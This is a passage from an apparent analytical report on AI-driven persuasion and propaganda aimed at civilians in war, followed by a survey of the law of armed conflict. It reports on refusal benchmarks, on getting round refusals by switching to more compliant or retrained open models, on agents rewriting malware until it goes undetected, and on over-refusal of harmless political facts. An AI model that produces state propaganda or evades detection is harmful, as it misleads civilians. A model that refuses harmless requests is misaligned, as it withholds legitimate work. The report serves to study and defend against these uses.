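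A strategy based on facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

The BBC's wartime broadcasts to Italy show a similar pattern. They helped partisans who had already chosen to fight but won few lasting converts. A model working for a foreign military might therefore be better at mobilizing a government's existing opponents than at creating new ones. But protesting in Tehran is dangerous and takes much longer than signing a petition in Britain, so success with petitions may not carry over to protests.

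Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations when they compared models with people. After talking to Claude, participants gave Save the Children 21.3 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 points. Claude's result is impressive, but no participant could lose more than £1.

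### When a model has instructions to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested tactics closer to those used in wartime threats. The study had 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Some talked to a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as fear, guilt and false urgency. Others talked to a version with the same hidden goal but instructed not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured the same choice.

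On public policy, both versions changed more opinions than the cards did and led more people to agree to sign a petition. The version instructed to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other, but was not detectably more persuasive. On finance and health, the instructions to manipulate did make it more persuasive on some measures.

Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to persuade less than those without. Such appeals may put people off, or the model may have used them when its other arguments were failing. Either way, the result is a poor guide to the effect of texts such as "Wait for death", whose senders may want only to frighten people. A threat from someone who is firing missiles is also far more believable than a chatbot's warning about public policy.

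The differences between countries may matter more for wartime use. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. For example, Indians were more willing to sign and to donate on public policy questions, although fewer became more convinced of what they already believed. There is little reason to expect results from Britain to hold in Lebanon or Iran if they do not hold in India.

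### How long the effects last

Several studies contacted participants again after the conversation. The table shows how much of the immediate effect on opinion remained.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | More than a month | About a third |
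| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | About a seventh |

In the longest of these studies, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

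An evacuation warning has to work for only an hour or two, so it does not matter if its effect fades later. Fading matters much more to a sender who wants people to turn against their government, because those people may wait months for a chance to act and will hear their government's arguments every day in the meantime. The sender could keep talking to them, but researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect, strengthen it or annoy people.

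### The dispute over personalization

A model could also fit its message to what the sender knows about one recipient. Studies of such personalization seem to contradict one another.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 out-persuaded human debaters in roughly two-thirds of trials when it had demographic details about its opponent. The same paper describes four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than messages without personalization. But Argyle and colleagues found that personalized messages were only modestly more persuasive than a well-written general message.

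The 2025 experiments on British adults are the largest test of personalization. In some conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. In others, they used models trained on data that also included nine personal details, such as age, gender and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

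| Study | What the model knew | Format | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographic details | Debate | A human debater | Large |
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Written message | AI messages without personalization | Clear |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions and reasons, sometimes with personal details | Conversation | AI conversations without personalization | 0.43 points |

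Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what was compared. The two-thirds figure comes from comparing personalized GPT-4 with a person, so it includes every other advantage GPT-4 had, such as speed and knowledge. Measuring what the personal data adds requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Salvi and colleagues also ran debates without the data, but Hölbling and colleagues list only 300 participants for each comparison between GPT-4 and people. That is too few to detect a gain as small as the British one.

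The benefit of personalization probably also depends on the format. A chatbot that starts out knowing nothing about someone can learn a great deal from their first reply and adapt to it, so information supplied in advance adds little. A single written message cannot adapt to the reader's response, which may be why Matz and colleagues found a clearer benefit from personalization.

They also used a different kind of data. A person's age and party are a crude guide to which argument will persuade them, and a psychological profile may be a better one. Few armies can ask enemy civilians to fill in a personality questionnaire, but researchers have estimated personality traits from people's Facebook likes.

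The British estimate is the most reliable one for conversations, because it compares like with like and comes from tens of thousands of people. It implies that personal data makes a chatbot about 5% more persuasive. The gain could well be larger for a single text, but the evidence there is weaker.

A model can at least personalize a message. Meguellati and colleagues showed 400 people advertisements written for their personality type. Participants preferred the model's advertisements 51.1% of the time and human experts' 48.9%, which is effectively a tie. Since both kinds were personalized, the result doesn't show whether personalization helped. Liking an advertisement is also different from acting on it.

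Personal information can also have other uses in war. The Israeli officers who phoned Mahmoud Shaheen in Gaza used his full name and knew his son's, which showed him how much they knew. When a warning names a building, the people who live there can tell whether they need to leave. The experiments measured neither effect because they used personal data to choose arguments. The name of the building probably matters more to a frightened person deciding whether to run than a tone that suits their personality.

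### Would it work on an enemy population?

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) is the experiment that comes closest to testing a population at war. It asked 200 Israelis, in Hebrew, five yes-or-no questions on domestic policy, such as whether to tax fatty food or increase child allowances. Half then talked on Telegram with a person or a GPT-4 chatbot, while the rest read paragraphs written by one or the other. All of them then answered the questions again.

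Participants who talked to the chatbot changed 19.2% of their answers, and those who talked to a person changed 23.6%. With written paragraphs, the figures were 18.4% for the machine and 21.2% for people. The researchers concluded that machines and people were about equally persuasive. But each group had only 50 people, and every group received arguments, so some participants may have changed answers because they were unsure. Participants did change their answers more often when the chatbot disagreed with them, which suggests that its arguments had some effect.

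This is useful evidence that a chatbot can argue in Hebrew on an ordinary messaging app. But the Israelis were discussing child allowances with a chatbot that had no connection to an enemy, so it is weak evidence about what an Iranian chatbot could do.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a wartime project in which more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, some of them from Gaza, used language models to help draft joint statements between April and July 2024. At least 84% of participants on each side supported the final statements. But the participants already worked for peace, and the models helped them find points of agreement, so the project does not show whether a model could persuade someone who wanted no contact with the other side.

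None of the persuasion experiments recruited people in Gaza, Lebanon, Ukraine, Russia or Iran. The field trial with Russians tested emails by human experts.

#### Who is speaking

In the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. In the advertising study, people were less likely to prefer an advertisement they recognized as machine-written, but they may have guessed that a machine wrote the advertisements they already disliked. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the chatbot's stated identity at random.

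Enemy civilians would probably care much more about whom the machine works for. A speaker can persuade people who know its motive. Nature Asia reported that the voters in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them. But that AI was arguing for a candidate, whereas a wartime chatbot would be working for a country that is attacking the people it talks to. The Croatian villagers who became more nationalist after hearing Serbian radio are a better warning of what might happen.

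Researchers could test this by having the same chatbot make the same argument and telling participants, at random, that it worked for their own government, a neutral charity or an enemy army. An enemy sender could try to avoid the problem by hiding its identity, but it would then lose the authority that makes an official evacuation warning worth obeying.

#### Getting people to talk

The experiments also don't test the hardest part of the process, which is getting people to engage. Their participants had already agreed to have a conversation, and in the contest with debaters the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this engagement would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

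Suppose, using invented numbers, that a military texts 1,000,000 people and one in a thousand has a conversation with the model. If the conversation makes 10% of them do something they would not otherwise have done, it changes the behaviour of 100 people. A fixed text read by 300,000 people would achieve the same by changing the behaviour of one reader in 3,000. A much less persuasive message can therefore match a conversation if far more people read the message than are willing to have the conversation.

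The people who reply would also be unusual. In Lebanon they could go to prison for replying, so most would be sympathetic, desperate or careless, and some would work for Hezbollah. This group might be useful to a recruiter, but it would be a poor audience for someone hoping to change public opinion.

#### Finding a willing model

Some companies train their models to refuse to write propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would write content supporting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 relayed the claim in 9% of its responses, compared with about 91% for Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral.

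A sender can therefore choose a more willing model, which need not be large. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small, freely available model from Meta with a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop.

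## What automation changes about cost and scale

By the end of March 2024 the Israeli military had sent 170 recorded calls into Gaza for every live one. Even before language models, resending a recording cost very little, but a conversation cost more because every live call occupied someone who spoke good Arabic.

### A million conversations

Suppose a military wants to hold one million conversations of six minutes each. Human callers cost $20 an hour, including equipment and supervision. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, which is a piece of a word. The model rereads its instructions and the conversation so far before each reply, so it reads far more tokens than it writes.

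cost of human callers = conversations × hours per conversation × hourly cost

cost of a model = conversations × (tokens read × price per token read + tokens written × price per token written)

| | Human callers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation | 6 minutes | 8,000 tokens read, 1,000 written |
| Assumed price | $20 an hour | $2 per million tokens read, $10 per million written |
| Cost per conversation | $2.00 | $0.026 |
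| Cost of one million | $2,000,000 | $26,000 |

All the inputs are assumed round numbers, including the model prices, which vary widely. But the cost gap is large enough to remain even if those numbers are far off. If the model cost ten times as much, perhaps because it had to generate speech, the bill would be $260,000, still about an eighth of the human bill.

A state at war can afford $2 million, so needing fewer people may matter more than saving money. The human callers would need 100,000 hours, which is 125 people working eight hours a day for 100 days, and all of them would have to speak the enemy's language well. A model could hold thousands of conversations at once.

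Even so, Israel could probably have made more live calls in Gaza than it did. At six minutes each, its 100,000 live calls would have taken 10,000 hours, or less than two weeks for 100 callers. Money probably wasn't the obstacle. Trusted Arabic speakers may have been scarce, or the military may have thought recordings were good enough.

### Delivery, attention and trust

Automation lowers the cost of holding a million conversations, but the military must still find a million people willing to talk. If one person in a thousand responds to a text, it must send a billion texts, about 11 for every person in Iran. At one cent each, the texts would cost $10 million, nearly 400 times as much as the automated conversations. Even if one person in ten responds, the texts would cost $100,000, about four times as much as the conversations. Lower prices also don't help while the network is down, as Iran's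 was for much of spring 2026.

Cheap production doesn't create an audience. OpenAI (2025) described a campaign that used an AI newsreader on YouTube and TikTok. Its 50 YouTube videos drew about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared them or news outlets had cited them. The campaign's main X account had 172 followers. PRISONBREAK's fake accounts also had trouble finding an audience in Iran.

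Having people check what the model says adds to the cost. If a person spends one minute reviewing each conversation, a million reviews take almost 17,000 hours and cost about $333,000, roughly 13 times the cost of running the model. Skipping the review would be reckless if the conversations were about where to shelter. A model that gave wrong directions in 1% of those conversations would misdirect 10,000 people, and their neighbours would have good reason to ignore the next warning.

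### A propaganda site before and after AI

Covert campaigns used to need many staff. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, during the 2016 US election (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*). That is only about 2.5 items per person per week. Either the count misses much of their output or they spent most of their time on other work, such as running fake accounts. Automating the writing might therefore replace fewer of them than the headcount suggests.

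The best evidence of how adopting AI changes a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September the operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that they had an OpenAI model rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one that described an article's tone as cynical about NATO.

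The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slowed in the two months before the change, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as the baseline, which avoids exaggerating the increase. The range of subjects also widened. The operators could now add their slant to ordinary news stories instead of depending on sites that already shared it. The model also scored stories for importance, probably to help the operators choose which ones to use.

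The change did not noticeably reduce quality. In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. Articles from both periods persuaded readers. The earlier ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The operators may have changed other things in September 2023, so AI may not explain the whole increase. The model gave them text that looked original, but it did not save them a newsroom's wages, because copying other people's articles already cost almost nothing. Most of the new text was padding to make the site look real, so that people would believe a dozen or so invented stories. Members of the US Congress repeated one of these, a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The study does not show whether extra padding helped such stories spread.

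Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found in *Cheap Tricks* that AI had made influence campaigns in general faster and larger. They call the output "AI slop" in the report's subtitle, although researchers had expected AI to make the campaigns more sophisticated as well.

### Many languages and many versions

Operators already use models to write in languages they don't know well. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes people who gave ChatGPT instructions in Russian and received comments mostly in English. They told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. One of them also produced German posts for a Telegram channel that criticized Ukraine and the German government.

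The articles on the campaign's website did not come from OpenAI's models, and they show why the operators wanted the models' help. One article called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

Senders don't always use the tools available to them. The recorded calls that offered Israelis work as spies in September 2025 were in broken Hebrew, although an experiment published that year had already used a chatbot to argue in Hebrew.

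A model can also word the same message differently for every recipient. Squad303 varied its wording by hand to get past Russian filters, and a model could do this continuously. No public account describes a military using a model this way for wartime texts, so this use remains a forecast.

Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, offer weak evidence that influence campaigns have already made this change. They compared posts from the evenings of presidential debates in 2016 and 2024. The average overlap in wording between posts on the same subject fell from 0.99 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the 2016 posts came from a known Russian troll operation, while the 2024 posts came from a general collection of election posts. Ordinary people rarely repeat one another word for word, so the overlap would probably have fallen even if no one had used AI.

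### Invented people

Real campaigns use AI to support invented people, though human operators still seem to direct the campaigns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that an Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation, whose operators posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

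Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a more ambitious system, called the "Smart Propaganda System." It collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas, according to Lawfare. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University, one of the two researchers who revealed the documents, told The Record that older campaigns had relied on broad types such as single mothers in Michigan. GoLaxy instead made each persona for a single target. If the system works as described, it both selects recipients and writes to them, combining levels two and three of automation.

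It is far from certain that GoLaxy has these abilities. A *New York Times* report reproduced by the AI Incident Database presents them as the company's own private claims, and a company selling propaganda services has good reason to exaggerate. Vanderbilt University (2025) says that GoLaxy "apparently" ran campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Defense One (2025) reports that no one has publicly confirmed direct government control of the company. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes a large database on Taiwan, which is not evidence that the personas persuaded anyone.

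In laboratory tests, small models can stay in character without any company's help. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, assigned eight political characters to four models that run on ordinary hardware. The models wrote 11,520 replies to 180 Reddit discussions. The character explained more of a model's behaviour than the choice of model did. When the models answered counter-arguments, they kept more closely to their assigned ideology and produced more extreme content. This might suit a sender who wants a quarrel, but it could put off someone who was open to persuasion.

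Olejnik's experiment did not measure persuasion. It used a model rather than people to judge the replies, and a version of that model was also one of the four being tested. Each test covered a single reply, and writing one is much easier than keeping up a false identity for months. Olejnik suggests that unnatural consistency could help defenders spot fake accounts.

### Revision after feedback

A sender could also have a model track how people respond to its messages and revise them without waiting for a person. Hackers already do something similar with malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected.

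Persuasion is harder to automate this way than malware, because software can test whether malware works, but a sender can't see what recipients believe. The sender can count clicks and replies, as the organizers of the email trial in Russia counted visits to a video, but a model that revises messages to raise that count might just learn to write more alarming ones.

The fullest demonstration of such a cycle is a simulation in *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), in which language models played both civilians and propagandists on a social network. A manager, also run by a model, reviewed progress and gave the propagandists new guidance. In the main tests, 1,000 propagandists tried to influence 10,000 civilians, and the largest run had ten times as many of each. The researchers compared each campaign with a matching run that had no propagandists.

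Another model rated the posts that civilians saw, and a formula then changed their opinions:

change in opinion = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × rate of change × direction of the message × confidence in the rating

The campaigns moved opinion in the intended direction. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust in Russia rose 0.13 points more than in the matching runs, and in a separate test, trust in public institutions fell 0.34 points more.

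As Olejnik and colleagues say, these numbers do not estimate real persuasion. The formula assumes that a relevant message from a trusted source changes people's opinions, so some change is almost guaranteed. It also doesn't seem to allow for backlash. The manager received reports on changes in the civilians' opinions, which a real sender cannot see. The simulation also had one propagandist for every ten civilians, which in Iran would mean about 9 million accounts.

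The simulation shows that software can run every stage of a campaign, from planning to revision, using thousands of accounts. Olejnik and colleagues predict the emergence of real "AI swarms", groups of agents that keep stable identities and work towards a shared goal while looking like unconnected people.

### What AI companies have caught

Most operations that AI companies have exposed used models to support work that people were already doing. The clearest example is "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category 5 on a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads. Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny.

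Russian operators also ran a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material seemed to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but the operation's reach probably came more from its unwitting employees than from the volume of machine-written text.

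Governments also use models for office work. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft doctrine for their influence campaigns and to plan the supreme leader's funeral.

Companies can only report on operators who used their models and got caught. Olejnik argues that a covert operation has good reason to avoid outside services, because they can expose its aims and targets. An intelligence agency that ran a model on its own computers would not appear in these reports. The public record may therefore understate how important AI is to covert campaigns.

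### What refusals can stop

A company can train its model to refuse a request and can close the requester's account. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort. Monitoring users' requests may therefore be more useful than any single refusal.

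Models differ greatly in what they refuse, as the propaganda test InfoOps Bench showed. Quelle and colleagues update the test's claims every week and give each model an integrity score, which is the percentage of responses in which the model neither repeats the claim at full strength nor makes it worse. In July 2026, the 17 models scored from 9.3% to 91.0%.

Model size does not explain the difference, and the developer's choices seem to matter more. Mistral's three models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all complied with 88–91% of requests. Claude Opus 5 complied slightly more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

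Quelle and colleagues also tested harmless political facts and well-supported criticisms of China. The table shows how often six of the models complied.

| Model | State-backed claims | Harmless facts | Criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
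| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Haiku's high integrity score partly reflects caution about politics in general. A model that avoids political or military subjects might also refuse to translate a real evacuation warning, which this test did not cover. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash refused to criticize China much more often than they refused to state harmless facts, so some of their refusals look like censorship. The models also differed in how fully they complied. In more than 60% of their responses, the Mistral models invented details that made the claim more harmful, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did and often toned the claim down.

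The test used only English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages. It measured whether the models would write a post but not whether the post would persuade anyone. It included no claims from Israeli or American sources, so it does not show how the models would respond to a request from either country's military.

A model's refusal stops only people who need that particular model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. Closing accounts doesn't always work either. Anthropic describes hackers who used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

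Developers cannot apply such controls to models that anyone can download. They cannot see what people ask a copy on a private computer, close a user's account or take the copy back, and users can retrain the model to refuse less. Google's Gemma 4 31B, the downloadable model used in the main IO Factory runs, complied with requests for 78% of the state-backed claims in the benchmark.

Refusals by AI models can still deny careless or poorly equipped operators the best models and force others to run their own. But Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting models and more into detecting campaigns and the accounts and networks behind them. For texts to enemy civilians, phone companies would do most of that work, since they can block a suspicious sender whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

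## What international humanitarian law allows and forbids

International humanitarian law (IHL) permits most propaganda aimed at enemy civilians, including many lies. A phone company can block a text whether or not the sender broke that law.

### The permissive starting point

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, governs wars between states. Article 37(2) permits ruses of war, including misinformation, as long as they break no other rule. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha, legal advisers to the International Committee of the Red Cross, write in *Foghorns of war* that international humanitarian law has no provision protecting the truth and lets a party incite civilians to oppose the other side. According to Just Security, the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential expert study of the law on cyber operations, takes the same view of leaflets and broadcasts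 to civilians.

The strictest rules, such as the ban on targeting civilians, apply to "attacks", which Article 49(1) defines as acts of violence. *Digital Psychological Operations and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Brown, 2023) concludes that a message rarely qualifies. Under the usual test, a cyber operation is an attack if the sender could reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or damage objects.

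Brown describes some borderline cases. A flashing image sent to someone with epilepsy could injure that person directly. In eastern Ukraine, Russian forces used text messages as a step in attacks on soldiers. They texted soldiers' families that their sons had been killed, and when a worried relative rang the soldier, they located his phone and shelled the position.

The text alerts sent in June 2025 telling Israelis to avoid bomb shelters are arguably closer to an attack on civilians. But a missile would have caused any injury, and only after the recipient had believed the text. Lawyers have not settled whether a message that leads to injury this indirectly counts as an attack.

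### Threats meant to terrorize

Article 51(2) of the Protocol bans "acts or threats of violence" whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Gavin Logan and Kevin Coble, two US military officers writing in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), divide the rule into two elements, the act or threat of violence and the primary purpose of spreading terror. Words alone can satisfy the first.

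The leading case is that of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. In 2006 the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, upheld his conviction for terrorizing the city's civilians through sniping and shelling. The appeals judges held that terror must be the principal aim of the acts or threats but need not be the only one. A court can infer that aim from their nature, manner, timing and duration. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the population was terrified.

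When governments negotiated the Protocol, some wanted to ban any act that spread terror, whatever its purpose. France's delegate replied that attacks in traditional wars inevitably frightened civilians, so the law should ban only acts intended to spread terror. That view prevailed. The British military manual, which Brown quotes, therefore says the rule does not cover terror caused by "genuine warnings of impending attacks".

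The threatened violence must also be unlawful, such as an attack on civilians or indiscriminate shelling. Threatening to bomb an army base does not break the rule, even if it terrifies people nearby. The judges at Galić's trial defined terror as "extreme fear" and gave the example of a credible, well-publicized threat to bombard a civilian settlement indiscriminately. Brown points out that nobody has settled how widely a threat must circulate. A text message to one person could be enough, because the tribunal treated individual civilians as part of the civilian population.

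A sender can break this rule without committing a war crime. *Crime of terror*, a collection of rulings published by the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor, includes a 2009 judgment that the crime requires grave consequences for the victims, though these can be psychological. The judges also disagreed over whether customary law made terrorizing civilians a crime at the time. The majority held that it did, and that view survived a final challenge in 2021, but the statute of the International Criminal Court does not list terror as a separate war crime.

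### "A whole civilization will die tonight"

On 7 April 2026, the day before a ceasefire with Iran, President Trump wrote online that "a whole civilization will die tonight". In Axios' *Trump's Iran threats raise moral stakes for military members* (2026), Rachel VanLandingham, a former legal adviser at US Central Command, said the threat was itself a war crime. Diakonia's *Statement on reported threats against civilians and civilian infrastructure in Iran* called such threats "legally prohibited".

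*There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (2026), a post on a Duke University blog, read Trump's words as negotiating hyperbole but still called them seriously wrong, because they suggested that a plainly illegal attack was coming. The post did not discuss Article 51(2), but its reading of Trump's motive matters under that rule. Terror among civilians may have been a side effect if he wanted to frighten Iran's leaders into a deal, but if he wanted to pressure those leaders by terrifying their people, the hope of a deal would be no defence.

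The first element is easy to establish, since no lawful attack could destroy a civilization. For the second, *Trump's 'Civilization' Threat* (2026) treats Trump's public statements as evidence of intent, including an earlier threat to send Iran "back to the Stone Ages". Global News reported that Iranians at home and abroad reacted with fear. One can reasonably argue that the threat broke the rule, but a prosecutor would also have to prove grave consequences.

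### Warnings and constant care

Article 57(2)(c) requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Lahmann (2025), in *Should States Use Social Media to Warn Civilians in Armed Conflict?*, gives three tests of whether a warning is effective:

- It leaves people enough time to protect themselves.
- It reaches the people whom the attack is likely to affect, or local authorities who can protect them.
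- It makes clear what they should do, such as take shelter or leave.

The exception to the duty to warn civilians covers attacks that depend on surprise. Lahmann notes that scholars want to interpret it narrowly where fighters and civilians live close together. People who stay after a warning are still civilians, and the attacker must still count them when judging whether the expected harm is excessive.

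Article 57(1) adds a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. A party can breach this duty through carelessness alone.

This duty can conflict with the freedom to deceive. In May 2021 the Israeli military falsely announced on Twitter that ground troops were attacking in Gaza. Israeli media reported that the aim was to lure Hamas fighters into tunnels that Israel could then bomb. Misleading Hamas was a permissible ruse, but Lahmann asks what would have happened if civilians had believed the post, fled from the border and sheltered in a district that Israel was about to bomb. In Ukraine, Russian forces repeatedly announced offensives that never came, and civilians also based decisions on those announcements.

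Lahmann concludes that a state cannot rely on online channels to meet its duty to warn while also using them for deception and propaganda. This conclusion is persuasive for public posts but would go too far for direct calls, since a call that names a building and gives its residents time to leave can be effective even if the state is also lying on social media. Lahmann proposes that militaries set up channels used only for warnings and stop officials from making statements that undermine them.

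### Perfidy, emblems and encouraging crimes

Some deception is always illegal. Article 37(1) bans perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by abusing their trust in the protection of IHL. Promising soldiers safe surrender in order to shoot those who accept, and then shooting them, is perfidy. The rule protects civilians mainly by making it safer for soldiers to trust people who appear unarmed.

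Article 38 bans misuse of the red cross, the red crescent and other protective signs, whether or not anyone gets hurt. SMEX accused Israel of creating a WhatsApp group in Lebanon that offered fake rescue services. The group would have broken this rule if it had used one of these signs. Even without a sign, such a group could make people distrust real rescuers. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha argue that disinformation intended to obstruct relief work is hard to reconcile with the duties to respect relief workers and let them operate.

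A party must also not encourage others to violate IHL. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in 1986 to a manual on psychological operations that the CIA had supplied to rebels in Nicaragua. It based the duty on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them. A message may therefore urge people to strike or protest, but not to murder prisoners or bomb a market.

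Inviting an adult civilian to help one side is not, by itself, encouragement to violate IHL, but the civilian loses protection from attack while taking a direct part in hostilities. Children have stronger protection, because a party must not encourage them to take part in hostilities. Pontus Winther, whose thesis is summarized in the Swedish Defence University's *Strong legal protection against communication influence in war*, gives the example of a game that gets children to photograph enemy combat vehicles. Sending in the pictures may count as taking part. The online map on which Iran's texts invited Israelis to mark sensitive sites would raise the same problem if it attracted children.

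### Displacement, coercion and recruitment

The Fourth Geneva Convention has stricter rules, but most of them cover only "protected persons", meaning civilians in the hands of a foreign party to the conflict or an occupying power. Civilians whom an enemy can reach only by phone do not normally qualify.

Article 49 bans forcible transfers from or within occupied territory. The occupier may temporarily evacuate an area if people's safety or imperative military reasons require it. It must then provide proper accommodation as far as practicable and let people return once hostilities in the area end.

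Article 31 bans physical or moral coercion of protected persons, particularly to obtain information. An officer would probably break this rule by phoning someone in occupied territory and refusing to say where a strike would land until they revealed where gunmen were. Asking after a full warning is less clearly coercive, though the person may still feel unable to refuse.

Article 51 of the Fourth Geneva Convention bars an occupier from using pressure or propaganda to get protected persons to enlist in its forces. Costa Rica says in its official position on cyber operations that this ban also applies online. The ban does not cover Unit 504's leaflets over Beirut or Iran's Telegram offers to Israelis, because neither sender occupied the territory it targeted and because informing is different from enlisting.

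Article 27 protects people from threats, insults and public curiosity. Costa Rica says that posting photographs or videos of protected civilians can violate their dignity. In Winther's example, someone films abuse and sends the recording to the victim's relative. That could be cruel treatment, or even torture, of the relative.

### Which states and wars the rules cover

Russia and Ukraine are parties to Protocol I, but the three main belligerents in the wars with Iran are not. The United States and Iran signed it without ratifying it. Israel did not sign, although it accepts the principle of distinguishing civilians from fighters, according to JURIST's *UN prompts Iran to extend civilian protections during ongoing conflict*.

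Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, which limits the effect of not joining. The table follows the ICRC's study of customary law. The study is influential but not binding, and the United States has criticized it.

| Rule | Main treaty article | Whom it protects | Does it bind states outside the Protocol? | Does it apply in internal conflicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
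| No threats meant to terrorize | Protocol I, 51(2) | All civilians | Yes, as custom | Yes, also under Protocol II, 13(2) |
| Effective advance warning | Protocol I, 57(2)(c) | Civilians whom an attack may affect | Yes, as custom | Yes, as custom |
| Constant care | Protocol I, 57(1) | All civilians | Yes, as custom | Yes, as custom |
| No perfidy | Protocol I, 37(1) | Adversaries, mainly fighters | Yes, as custom | Yes, as custom |
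| No misuse of emblems | Protocol I, 38 | Medical and relief workers, and those who need them | Yes, as custom | Yes, as custom |
| No encouraging violations | Geneva Conventions, 1 | Whoever the violated rule protects | Yes, through the Conventions | Yes |
| No forced displacement | Fourth Convention, 49 | People in occupied territory | Yes, through the Convention | Yes, under separate rules |
| No coercion for information | Fourth Convention, 31 | Protected persons | Yes, through the Convention | Not this article |
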